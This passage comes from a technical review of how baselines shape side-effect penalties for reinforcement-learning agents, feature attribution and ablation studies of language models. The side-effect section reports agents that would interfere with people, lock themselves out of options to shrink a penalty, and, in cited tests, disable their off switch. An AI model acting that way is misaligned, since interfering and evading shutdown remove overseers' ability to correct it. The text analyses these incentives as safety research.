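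Krakovna's other remedy is to restart the inaction baseline whenever the agent receives a task reward. In the Vase environment, the agent is rewarded when it rescues the vase, so from then on it is compared with a world in which the vase is already safe. In the door example, the agent gets no reward until it reaches the store, so on the way it is still compared with a world in which the door is closed. This remedy fails if the designer also gives small rewards for progress, because a reward for getting through the door would make the open door part of the baseline. The method also needs rollouts at each restart and at the end, to catch effects that have not happened yet.

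Both remedies are less convenient than the stepwise baseline, which depends only on the previous state. The inaction baseline also depends on how much time has passed, which standard reinforcement learning methods do not handle as easily. Krakovna suggested picking one state at random from the do-nothing future and using it as the baseline throughout. A designer could also compute a single penalty at the start by simulating both the agent's policy and inaction. This requires a model of what every action does, whereas ordinary inaction rollouts require only a model of what happens when the agent does nothing.

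### The future-tasks method

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, derived a penalty from the idea that people may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. An agent that breaks a vase can't put flowers in it afterwards. In addition to the reward for its current task, the agent receives an auxiliary reward for keeping future tasks achievable:

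*r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) · E[γ^Nᵢ(s)]*

Each future task i is to reach one goal state. F(i) is the probability of task i, and Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps the agent would need to complete it from state s. β sets the importance of future tasks, and D(s) is 1 if the current task has ended and 1 − γ otherwise.

This reward can itself cause interference, which the paper defines formally. Remove the reward for the current task, so that only the auxiliary reward remains. Let W_π(s₀) be the total discounted auxiliary reward that an agent with policy π can expect from the starting state, and let π′ be a baseline policy, such as always doing nothing. There is an interference incentive if some policy π does better than the baseline policy:

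*W_π(s₀) > W_π′(s₀)*

In other words, an agent with no task would still have a reason to do something.

Suppose the sushi has only two states, uneaten and eaten. If the agent does nothing, a person eats the sushi, which is irreversible. The agent can instead hold on to the sushi, which keeps both states reachable. If β is 1, γ is 0.9 and the two future tasks are equally likely, then after the first step the agent collects 0.45 by doing nothing and 0.855 by holding on to the sushi, so it has an incentive to interfere. The incentive disappears only if a future task that needs eaten sushi is at least ten times as likely as one that needs uneaten sushi.

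To remove the incentive, the method runs the baseline policy from the start for as many steps as the agent has taken, which gives a baseline state s′. Two imagined agents then attempt each future task, one from the actual state s and one from s′, and the method gives the reward only when both have reached the goal. In the formula, this replaces Nᵢ(s) with the larger of Nᵢ(s) and Nᵢ(s′). If the person would otherwise have eaten the sushi, the imagined agent starting from s′ can never reach a state where it is uneaten, so the real agent gets no reward for keeping it.

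Krakovna and colleagues proved that this works in any deterministic environment, that is, one without chance. No policy in such an environment has a higher W than the baseline policy. For each future task, the larger of the two step counts is at least Nᵢ(s′), and more steps mean a smaller reward, so no policy can earn more than γ^Nᵢ(s′). An agent that follows the baseline policy earns exactly that amount, because its actual state is the baseline state.

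The proof does not rule out other bad incentives. In deterministic environments, the future-tasks method creates the same incentives as a version of relative reachability that counts only decreases in reachability. In the earlier tests, an agent with that version and the inaction baseline disabled the off switch, so an agent using the future-tasks method may well do the same.

Chance events also complicate the choice of baseline. Suppose that on 10% of occasions a person walks in and knocks over a vase. The agent should not interfere on those occasions, and should not break the vase itself on the other 90%. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that the baseline has to reflect what would have happened on this particular occasion, not an average over all of them. A simulator can replay the same chance events, but Krakovna and colleagues do not know how to do this outside simulation. *Challenges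 for Using Impact Regularizers* instead recommends comparing probabilities averaged over outside disturbances, because in chaotic environments even a harmless action can make one particular future look completely different. *SafeLife 1.0* also averages in its tests, comparing many sampled outcomes of acting with many sampled outcomes of inaction.

In the experiments, the baseline policy prevented interference. With exact calculation, the agent took the sushi in every episode without the baseline policy and in none with it. When a neural network estimated the values of future tasks, the baseline policy reduced the average from 0.64 to 0.05 interferences per episode. It did not change the number of side effects in the other environments.

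Krakovna and colleagues run the baseline policy from the start of the episode because, in the door example, a stepwise comparison would give the agent no reason to close the door. But none of their test environments involved a delayed effect, and they did not compare the two ways of applying the baseline, so this argument is their only support for the choice. They acknowledge that the choice again gives the agent an incentive to return a rescued vase to the belt, and they rely on the task reward to prevent this.

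They take the baseline policy as given and describe it as what happens by default, which may be neither safe nor good. Turner suggested training a less capable policy to represent what normally happens and using it as the baseline instead of inaction. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses doing nothing only as a comparison within the penalty. The agent can act, wait for a human or switch off, so doing nothing is not one of its options.

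### Paying to have fewer choices

Armstrong found another problem with penalties based on attainable utility. They can lead an agent to accept a loss in order to restrict its own later choices. He called such an agent time-inconsistent, because its present preferences conflict with those it will have later.

His example is a robot that earns a reward for reaching a blue button. Its penalty depends on how easily it could reach a red button, which it has no reason to press. Suppose the route to the blue button takes eight steps, and the robot's distance from the red button falls from seven squares to three and then rises to seven again. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value of being able to press the red button rises from 0.48 to 0.73 and falls back to 0.48. The penalty counts both changes and totals about 0.50.

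Now suppose the robot can first lock itself out of pressing the red button for fifteen steps. The value of being able to press it drops from 0.48 to 0.21, for a one-time penalty of 0.27. During the trip, the robot could always get back to the red button before the lock opens, so moving doesn't change when it could press it, and the penalty for each step is zero. Locking itself out lowers the robot's total penalty by 0.23, even though it never intended to press the button.

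The starting-state and inaction baselines create a similar incentive. Both compare the actual robot with one that stayed seven squares from the red button, so the actual robot benefits from making sure it can't reach the button any sooner than that robot could.

Armstrong later concluded that the problem came from the optimisation inside the penalty. Removing an action can lower attainable utility, and so change the penalty, even if the agent would never have taken that action. The same is true of reachability, but not of a penalty that counted broken vases, because the count depends on the state of the world and not on what the agent could do next. Changing the baseline therefore does not remove the problem, but changing the deviation measure might. Overman and Bayati, for example, allow any scoring function in place of attainable utility, including ones without this optimisation.

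Rohin Shah replied that the inconsistency depends on treating the lock as outside the environment. If the description of the environment includes whether the lock is on, the penalty is an ordinary function of states and actions, and an agent with such a reward function is normally time-consistent. Armstrong made a similar point himself. But the robot locks itself out under either description. Shah said the problem is then that the reward depends on whether the agent has restricted its actions, which designers presumably don't want. Naiff and Goel discuss how acting through another system can also change what a penalty measures.

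People can manipulate a comparison too, by choosing the default after seeing the result. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes charging for the risks of agents' actions and fixing the default action in advance by contract, so that an agent's operator can't pick the default that gives the lowest charge. But the contract's default can depend on what has happened so far, so an agent might still affect the comparison through its earlier actions.

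## Feature attribution: what counts as a missing input

Feature attribution is used to explain why a model gave a particular output, such as why an image classifier reported a goldfinch or why a bank's model predicted that an applicant would default. It divides the output among the model's inputs, called features, according to how much each contributed. This can reveal that a model relies on something its designers never intended.

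Measuring a feature's contribution means comparing the model's output with and without that feature. But most models cannot run with an input missing, so the analyst has to choose a substitute value. These substitute values make up the baseline, written x′, and the actual input is written x.

### Two ways to divide an output

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the proceeds of a joint venture among the players. Let N be the set of players and v(S) the amount that a group S would earn by itself. Player i receives

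*sᵢ = Σ over groups S without i of [|S|! (|N| − |S| − 1)! / |N|!] · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))*

In other words, the players join one at a time in a random order, and each receives the average amount that their arrival adds.

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) applies this to a model f by treating the features as players. It defines v(S) as the model's output when the features in S have their actual values and all the others have their baseline values, and calls this method Baseline Shapley.

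Integrated gradients, which dates from 2017, moves all the features together along a straight line from the baseline to the input:

*IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα*

The derivative measures how strongly the output responds to feature i at one point on the line. The integral averages this response over the whole line, and the first factor multiplies the average by how far the feature has moved. The method needs a model with gradients, such as a neural network, whereas Baseline Shapley also works on decision trees.

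With both methods, the attributions add up to the same total:

*Σᵢ attributionᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)*

The attributions therefore explain the difference between two outputs, and the baseline determines which difference. Sundararajan and Najmi show that different definitions of v give very different Shapley values. Supporters of the Shapley value often cite the proof that it is the only division with certain desirable properties, but that proof does not settle which attributions to use, because it applies only once someone has defined v.

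### A worked example

Suppose f = x₁ · x₂ and the input is (2, 1). The output could be a worker's pay, with x₁ as the hours worked and x₂ as the hourly rate. Integrated gradients gives these results from three baselines:

| Baseline | f(x) − f(x′) | Attribution to x₁ | Attribution to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2 − 0 = 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 2 − 0 = 2 | 2 | 0 |
| (3, 1) | 2 − 3 = −1 | −1 | 0 |

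From the baseline (0, 0), the line runs through the points (2α, α). The derivative of the output with respect to x₁ is x₂, which averages ½ along the line, and x₁ changes by 2, so its attribution is ½ × 2 = 1. The derivative with respect to x₂ is x₁, which averages 1, and x₂ changes by 1, so its attribution is also 1. From (0, 1), x₂ doesn't change, so its attribution is 0. From (3, 1), x₁ falls by one hour, so its attribution is negative.

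The first two baselines have the same output, so the total to explain is the same, but moving from the first to the second shifts half the credit from the rate to the hours. The third baseline changes the sign of the credit for the hours. The worker's two hours raised the pay by 2 compared with someone who did no work at the same rate, but lowered it by 1 compared with a colleague who worked three hours.

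Baseline Shapley gives the same numbers here. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) proves that the two methods agree on any simple product of features. They can disagree on other functions. For x₁ · x₂² with the baseline (0, 0), Baseline Shapley gives 1 and 1, while integrated gradients gives about 0.67 and 1.33. With the baseline (0, 1), both give 2 and 0, so in this example changing the baseline changes the attributions more than changing the method does.

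### Black pixels

Many programs use zero as the default baseline, which for an image usually means solid black. A black pixel in the input image then has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0, so its attribution is zero however much the model relies on it. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, show this with a photograph of a killer whale, where integrated gradients leaves out the whale's black parts. A baseline of any other solid colour causes the same problem for pixels of that colour.

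They also imagine a medical model whose inputs include blood sugar. If a patient's blood sugar were zero, which would be fatal, an attribution method with a baseline of zero would assign it no part in the model's prediction of high risk.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, who introduced integrated gradients, knew that the method gives no credit to an input that matches its baseline, and they considered this correct because a missing feature should get none. That reasoning works when the baseline value represents absence, as zero words in a document may. It fails when the baseline is black and the input is a photograph of a black whale, because the black pixels are part of the whale.

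### Reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its main reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them. The official commentary on the rules, Regulation B, describes two ways to find these reasons, each with a different baseline. According to Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, the lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either among applicants at or slightly above the passing score or among all applicants.

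*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes a method, developed at the bank Wells Fargo, that applies Baseline Shapley with an approved applicant as the baseline. Lenders commonly choose an applicant with near-perfect values, though Nair and colleagues think a percentile such as the median is more reasonable. They also discuss using the nearest point at which the model would have approved the loan, which shows applicants the smallest change they need to make. But this point differs for each applicant, which may be hard to explain to customers.

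Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measured how much the choice of comparison group matters. They simulated five sets of credit records and examined 400 refused applicants from each. They compared each refused applicant with 50 others who had only just passed, and averaged the attributions. In one version they picked the 50 at random, and in the other they picked those the model treated as most similar to the refused applicant. Switching between the two changed the leading reason for 32% of applicants. Errors in the model mattered much less. Replacing the model with the true formula behind the simulation, while keeping the same comparison group, changed the leading reason for 6.8%.

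One applicant had a recent, seriously overdue account and was using 53% of the credit available on their credit cards and other revolving accounts. The table gives the contributions in log-odds of default, the scale on which the model adds up risk.

| Comparison group | Late payments | Revolving credit | Total difference, including other factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 chosen at random | 1.87 | −0.07 | 1.76 |
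| 50 most similar | 0.61 | 1.14 | 1.75 |

The random group also used 53% of its available credit on average, but only about half of its members had any late payments, so the applicant's late payments stood out. Everyone in the similar group had late payments, but the group used only 27% of its available credit, so the applicant's credit use stood out. As in the first two rows of the product example, the total barely changed, but attribution shifted from one input to the other. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this applicant because the shift was unusually large.

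Shanklin and colleagues argue that a refused applicant should be compared with someone close to the approval boundary. A refusal notice has to explain why the lender refused the loan instead of approving it, and one of its purposes is to show applicants where they fell short. This argument counts against using the profile in Nair and colleagues' illustration, which has favourable values at the 75th percentile of every predictor. But it gives no reason to prefer either of Sudjianto and Burakov's two groups, because everyone in both was close to the boundary.

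People who agree on a baseline can still disagree about which reasons to give. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and high credit use together add 4 to the risk score, though neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Baseline Shapley splits the 4 equally, 2 each, so a notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the high credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the reasons named. If the record of credit use was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

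### Simple substitutes and what they assume

Researchers have proposed many replacements for the zero baseline. The table covers the simplest ones, drawing on Sturmfels and colleagues, on *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) and on *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026).

| Baseline | What it assumes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero means absent | Zero may be an informative value |
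| Mean of the data | The average case is neutral | The average may never occur in reality |
| Blurred copy of the image | Information lies in fine detail | Smooth areas may get too little credit |
| Random noise | A missing pixel could have any value | Some pixels match the noise by chance and get no credit |

The choice of baseline affects some attribution methods more than others. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compared three baselines on 500 photographs, using a quality score where higher is better. Ordinary integrated gradients scored 0.156 with a zero baseline, 0.272 with the mean and 0.304 with a blurred copy. The paper's own method, which takes a different path from baseline to input, scored between 0.314 and 0.345 with the same three baselines.

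*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tested another modified method with twelve baselines and found no consistent pattern across image models. On one model, five solid-colour baselines scored between 0.537 and 0.538 on a deletion test, while the other seven ranged from 0.548 to 0.659. These results suggest that a well-designed method can make the choice of baseline matter less. But the average score can be stable even when the attributions of individual pixels change, which matters when someone uses attribution to investigate a single decision.

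### Averages over data

Expected gradients avoids choosing a single baseline. It draws many baselines from a distribution D, usually the training data, and averages the results:

*EGᵢ = E over x′ from D and α from 0 to 1 of [(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ]*

The attributions now add up to the difference between f(x) and the average output over D. A black pixel gets credit whenever the sampled images have a different colour there. D has to represent what "missing" should mean, so the user must choose a distribution instead of a baseline, as Sturmfels and colleagues acknowledge. Sudjianto and Burakov's attributions were already averages over 50 applicants, and they still depended on which applicants were used.

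Averaging can also hide disagreement between baselines. In the product example, weighting the three baselines equally produces attributions of about 0.67 and 0.33, which don't show that one of the baselines gave x₁ a negative attribution.

The method of averaging also matters. Some versions of the Shapley value fill in missing features using only the people in the data who match on the known features. Sundararajan and Najmi tried this on a model that predicts the progression of diabetes from ten features but ignores seven of them. The ignored features still received attributions because they were correlated with features the model used. Baseline Shapley correctly gave them zero. An auditor who used the first method to check whether a model uses a patient's sex could therefore wrongly conclude that it does.

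### A prediction with no preference

*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) defines missing information through the model's output. Its reference is the maximum-entropy prediction, which gives every class the same probability (0.1% each with 1,000 classes). The algorithm starts from the actual image and changes the pixels in small steps until the model's prediction is close to this reference, adding up the gradients along the way.

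This assumes that a model with no information would consider every class equally likely. For a rare disease, a doctor with no information about a patient would expect them to be healthy, so another reference might make more sense. Martino and Tschiatschek allow other references, including a tie between two chosen classes. Their method still uses a baseline image, which is the one where the algorithm stops. The attributions add up to the difference from that image, which depends on the algorithm's settings and may not quite produce the intended prediction.

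### A healthy version of the scan

In medicine, a missing signal can be a symptom. Some disorders of the oesophagus appear in pressure recordings as missing waves, so a zero baseline matches the diseased recording exactly where the attribution should be largest. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a healthy version of the same patient's scan as the baseline. The model should find little evidence of disease in this version, and it should look like a real scan and stay close to the original.

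They generated such scans with an autoencoder and a diffusion model, and compared them with standard baselines on three sets of medical images. The table shows the share of attribution that fell outside the area marked as diseased, so lower is better.

| Baseline | Oesophagus recordings | Chest X-rays | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 85% | 92% | 65% |
| Blurred scan | 89% | 87% | 81% |
| Random noise | 92% | 94% | 82% |
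| 50 training scans (expected gradients) | 83% | 92% | 75% |
| Healthy version (autoencoder) | 72% | 88% | 61% |
| Healthy version (diffusion) | 75% | 85% | 60% |

The healthy versions did best overall, though a simple blur slightly beat one of them on chest X-rays. Expected gradients did worse than zeros on brain scans. Averaging over 50 healthy scans from other people hardly helped, with shares of 82%, 92% and 74%, so it seems to matter that the baseline resembles the patient.

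This repair depends on the generator changing the diseased area and little else, and on the user wanting to know about the disease. Suppose a model has learned to recognise a hospital's label in the corner of its X-rays because that hospital treats sicker patients. If the healthy version keeps the label, those pixels don't change and their attribution is zero, just as black pixels get no attribution from a black baseline. The attribution would then highlight the lungs and hide the model's use of the label. Geiger and colleagues' measure would count this as a success, because it treats the diseased area as the correct place for attribution. They acknowledge elsewhere that their classifiers may use information from outside that area.

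### The tests need a baseline too

Researchers could in principle settle these disputes by testing which attributions best match the model's behaviour. Two of the most popular tests are deletion and insertion. Deletion replaces an image's pixels one after another, starting with those the attribution ranks highest, and adds up the model's score for the original class at each step. A low total is good because it means replacing the supposedly important pixels soon lowered the score. Insertion starts with every pixel replaced and restores the highest-ranked ones first, so a high total is good. Both tests require researchers to choose what to replace the pixels with.

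*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) examined how much this choice matters. It tested more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50, a standard image classifier, with 11 kinds of replacement, including solid colours, noise and shuffled pixels. The deletion tests used over 2,000 photographs, and the whole study covered more than 20,000 attributions. The ranking of methods under deletion changed greatly with the replacement, so a researcher could make a favoured method look better by choosing a replacement that suits it. The rankings were also unstable on a vision transformer, a second type of classifier.

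Insertion gave steadier rankings on ResNet50, but for a bad reason. The test begins with an image made entirely of replacement pixels, so about 80% of its score came from images very unlike those the model had trained on. Methods can do well by quickly making the image look normal again. For deletion, about 80% of the score came from images that were still fairly normal.

Picard and colleagues argue that the problem exists even in a linear model, where the output is a constant plus the sum of wᵢxᵢ. Replacing a feature with zero removes wᵢxᵢ, so the best deletion order depends on that product. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline ranks features in this order. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the output by wᵢ/2 on average, so the feature's value no longer matters and the best order depends only on the weights. They conclude that saliency, a method that ranks features by their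 weights, is then the best. (Their proof appears to have the order backwards, since adding positive noise to a feature with a positive weight raises the score. But the best order still changes with the replacement, which is their main point.)

Tests can also favour methods that share their baseline. When Sturmfels and colleagues removed pixels by blurring them, attributions with a blurred baseline did especially well. Martino and Tschiatschek found that a rival method based on blurring scored higher than their own on insertion and deletion tests that also used blur, and they suspect that the shared use of blur helped it. Their own method had the highest average score on five of six classifiers in a different insertion test, which also measures whether the sizes of the attributions match changes in the model's confidence.

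Picard and colleagues want a replacement that removes information without making the image abnormal. None of the 11 replacements they tested did both well. ResNet50 identified objects with high confidence in some images that contained only replacement pixels. Filling gaps with realistic content from an image generator can fail to remove the information. If a model recognises huskies by the snow behind them, for example, the generator may replace the snow with more snow. Picard and colleagues instead search for an image that produces zero activity in the layer just before the model's final one. This balanced the two aims better, but it assumes that zero activity means no information, and each model needs its own image.

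The result also depends on whether a test keeps or removes the features that an explanation names. Suppose a model flags any message that contains either of two words, a message contains both, and an explanation names only the first. Keeping only that word preserves the model's output, so the explanation passes a test of sufficiency. Removing only that word also leaves the output unchanged, so the explanation fails a test of comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these tests can rank two explanations in opposite orders, and argue that the explanation's purpose has to determine which test to use.

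Researchers can get around this problem by testing attributions on a model whose reasoning they already know. Sturmfels and colleagues altered a set of handwritten digits so that the brightness of the top left corner indicated the digit, and a network trained on them reached over 99% accuracy. Removing the corner patch confirmed that the network relied heavily on it. Expected gradients, with the training images as baselines, highlighted the corner. A simple edge detector, which does not use the network, highlighted the digit, as most people would have expected an attribution to do.

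## Ablation in language models: what replaces a removed part

Researchers use ablation to find which parts of a language model produce a behaviour, such as copying a name or refusing a request. They replace a part's activity with a substitute value and observe how the output changes. The substitute is the baseline, as it is for missing inputs in feature attribution.

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and process them in layers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token separately. These parts read from a shared running total and add their outputs to it. A part's output on a given prompt is its activation, a list of numbers.

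A circuit is a small set of parts and connections that recovers much of the full model's performance on a task. Researchers test whether a circuit is necessary by ablating only the circuit, and whether it is sufficient by ablating everything else.

### Activation patching

The usual method is activation patching, which takes the substitute from another run of the same model. For example, GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". To find out whether a particular attention head contributes to this, a researcher runs the model three times:

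1. In the clean run, the model processes the original prompt, and the researcher saves every activation.
2. In the altered run, the model processes a prompt in which John gives the apple, so the right answer is "Mary". The researcher saves these activations too.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the original prompt again, but the researcher replaces the head's activation with the one from the altered run. Everything after the head then recomputes as normal.

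If the model now favours "John" less, the head was passing on information that the answer depends on.

Researchers can also patch in the other direction, starting from the altered prompt and restoring one activation from the clean prompt. The two directions can produce different results when either of two parts is enough for a behaviour, as with the message that contained two flagged words. They can also differ when a behaviour needs both parts, because breaking either one stops the behaviour but restoring only one does not bring it back.

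### Five kinds of ablation

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) measures a part's importance by how much ablating it increases the model's error. The paper compares several substitutes, including the five in the table. The last column gives the error in a made-up example. In this example, a part's activation is 9 on half of the prompts and 11 on the other half, the model's output equals that activation, and the error is the squared change in the output.

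| Ablation | Substitute | Question it answers | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | What if the part added nothing? | 101 |
| Mean | The part's average activation | What if the part stopped responding to the prompt? | 1 |
| Resample | Its activation on another prompt, picked at random | What if the part responded to the wrong prompt? | 2 |
| Counterfactual | Its activation on a matched prompt with the relevant detail changed | What if the part received different information about that detail? | 4 |
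| Optimal | The constant that gives the lowest average error | How well could the model do without the part's information? | 1 |

In every row, the part carries the same information, which is whether the prompt is of the first or second kind. Zero ablation makes the part look about a hundred times as important as mean ablation does, because it also removes the constant 10 that the rest of the model relies on. The part never produces a zero, so the later layers were not trained to handle one.

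The mean can also be a value that the activation never takes. Suppose an activation is always −1 or 1, and the model uses only its square. The output is always 1, so the activation carries no useful information. But mean ablation replaces the activation with 0, which changes the output to 0. Resample ablation correctly gives an error of zero, as does optimal ablation, which would pick −1 or 1.

Li and Janson distinguish two ways ablation can harm performance. Deletion removes information the model needs. Spoofing inserts misleading information, so the model treats the prompt as a different one or receives a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Measures of importance should capture deletion, but zero, mean and resample ablation can all also cause spoofing. Counterfactual ablation reduces the risk of conflicting signals by keeping most of the prompt the same. However, it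 can leave useful information in place, and it requires designing suitable prompt pairs for each task.

The names of these methods vary. The three studies below that mention resampling or compare ablations mostly use the table's names, but "resample ablation" often means using a matched altered prompt, which Li and Janson would call counterfactual ablation.

### A small advantage in the Pythia models

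In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) investigated whether language models use different circuits for rare and common words. They used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Pythia's training data is public, so they could count how often each word occurred in it.

In the copying task, each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten distracting words, and then the first five words again, and the model had to predict the target. The words in a prompt all came from one of four frequency bands or, in a control condition, were sampled in proportion to their frequency. The team extracted three circuits per condition from each model, 75 in total. Their algorithm tested connections one at a time by removing them, and kept only those whose removal changed the model's predictions by more than a set amount. It took the substitute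 activations from an altered prompt with random words in place of the repeated ones, a method the paper calls resample ablation.

Circuits from the same band shared slightly more connections than circuits from different bands, which suggested that the models had specialised. To test this, the team started with the core of connections common to all five conditions. They then added the connections specific to one band, and compared the gain in accuracy on that band with the gain on the others. (The paper defines these as connections found in only one condition. But the gains it reports equal the whole difference between the core and the full circuit, so the test probably included every connection outside the core.)

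The table shows how much larger the gain was on a circuit's own band, in percentage points of accuracy. The numbers in brackets are Cohen's d, which divides a difference by the spread of the results. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if circuits had no real advantage on their own band.

| Model | Resample | p (resample) | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 2.3 (0.51) | 0.004 | 1.6 (0.28) | 1.2 (0.18) |
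| 160M | 2.2 (0.29) | under 0.001 | 1.5 (0.10) | 0.0 (0.00) |
| 410M | 1.6 (0.16) | 0.004 | 6.8 (0.39) | −0.1 (−0.16) |
| 1B | 2.8 (0.24) | 0.001 | 6.9 (0.56) | 0.0 (−0.14) |
| 1.4B | 2.3 (0.26) | 0.028 | 4.8 (0.56) | 0.1 (0.15) |

Under resample ablation, the advantage was small but statistically significant in every model, though another table in the paper gives somewhat different effect sizes for the same comparison, from 0.22 to 0.71. Under mean ablation, it was not significant in any model (p = 0.094 to 0.211). Under zero ablation, it almost disappeared, and the effect size changed sign in two models. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the advantage came from the resampling, not from real specialisation.

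The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. Zero ablation reduced accuracy to below 0.4% in the three largest models, so a difference could hardly show. Mean ablation kept the circuits working better. In those three models, the estimated advantage was larger under mean ablation than under resample ablation, but it missed significance because the estimates were less certain. Under mean ablation, the shared core's accuracy in these models was also at most 0.5%, so the gains started from almost nothing.

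Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that a result can be significant with one ablation method and not with another even if there is no real difference between the methods. On a second task, choosing between "is" and "are", Pythia-410M had a significant advantage of 1.9 points under resample ablation and an insignificant one of 0.2 points under zero ablation. But when the team compared the two methods directly, the difference was not significant (p = 0.22).

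Their broader finding, that the circuits do much the same computation, is more secure. The added connections helped other bands 81% to 97% as much as their own under resample ablation, and 66% to 96% as much under mean ablation. The team also swapped internal activations between prompts from different bands, without using the circuits. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped-in activation at least 94% of the time. When they trained small models to use two separate mechanisms, the same procedure detected the difference, because connections from one mechanism gave no benefit to the other. Changing the baseline could therefore remove the evidence for a two-point advantage, but it did not change the conclusion that most of the computation is shared.

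Accuracy depended more on which connections the team replaced than on what they replaced them with. In the largest model, the shared core was 12% accurate when they kept only its own connections, and 97% accurate when they kept every outgoing connection from the core's parts, as many circuit studies do.

### Where zero and the mean agree

In other models, the choice between zero and mean ablation makes almost no difference. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) looked for the units (single numbers in a layer's output) that language models use for grammar. They tested seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters on 67 grammatical phenomena, such as subject-verb agreement. For each phenomenon, they found the 1% of units whose activity differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They then ablated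 those units and tested whether the model still preferred the grammatical version of other sentences.

Across the phenomena, the accuracy losses under zero and mean ablation correlated at between 0.988 and 0.999 in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral, but at 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT2-XL. The correlations were high in the first five models because their mean activations were about 0.0001 or less, so the two methods substituted nearly the same number. In GPT2-XL the mean was often well away from zero.

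This agreement doesn't show that zero is a normal value for the ablated units, because the team gave them all the same value, the mean over all units in all layers, instead of each unit's own mean. Positive and negative activations cancel in such a mean, so it can be close to zero even if many individual units are usually far from zero. For example, a unit that is always near 5 and another that is always near −5 would both be set to 0.

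The choice of substitute also affected how much the grammar units stood out from random ones. Zero ablation of the grammar units lowered accuracy by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 points for the same number of random units. With mean ablation, the drops were 7.9 and 5.8 points, so the gap shrank from about 6 points to about 2. Most of this change probably came from GPT2-XL and Gemma, since the substitute hardly changed in the other five models.

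### A finding that survived the change

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, made a stricter comparison, using a separate mean for each part at each position in the prompt. They studied five models with up to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. They asked whether a task's circuit is consistent, meaning that the same parts recur across prompts, and specific, meaning that ablating it harms its own task more than ablating another task's circuit would.

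Circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks were consistent but not specific, and the reverse was true of circuits made of individual MLP neurons. With the main method for finding circuits, a typical prompt's circuit shared 89% of its heads and blocks with the circuit for the whole task, but only 4% of its neurons.

Li and Subramani ran these tests with zero ablation. They acknowledge that zero is arbitrary, because there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for a part, so they repeated the tests with mean ablation. The table shows how many more points of accuracy a task lost from ablating its own circuit than from ablating another task's, for each of two methods of finding circuits.

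| Circuit made of | Method of finding it | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and blocks | RelP | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons | RelP | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The sizes changed, but the conclusion did not. One reason is that a different replacement is much less likely to erase a gap of about 30 points than an advantage of 2 points. Another is that Li and Subramani replaced only the circuit and let the rest of the model run normally, whereas Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only the circuit, so more than 90% of the connections in the larger models carried substitute values. The more of a network someone replaces, the more the result is likely to depend on the replacement.

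### The case for optimal ablation

Li and Janson argue that optimal ablation is the right choice for measuring importance. If two substitutes both contain no information about the prompt, and the model does worse with one of them, the extra harm cannot come from the missing information. It must come from spoofing. The substitute that does least harm therefore gives the best estimate of what the information was worth. In symbols, the substitute for a part is the constant

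*a\* = argmin over a of E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]*

where M(X) is the model's normal output on a prompt X, M(X, a) is its output when the part's activation is a, and L measures the error.

They prove that zero, mean and resample ablation can never give a lower error than replacing the part with the best constant. Zero and the mean are themselves constants, so neither can do better. Resampling draws its substitutes at random without regard to the prompt, so its error is the average of the errors that many different constants would give, which cannot be lower than the smallest of them.

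On the task with Mary and John, the median part of GPT-2 small had an error under optimal ablation that was 11% of its error under zero ablation, 18% of its error under resample ablation and 33% of its error under mean ablation. By Li and Janson's reasoning, most of the apparent importance under the older methods came from spoofing. Optimal ablation also ranked the parts most similarly to counterfactual ablation, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.83 for mean and resample ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation.

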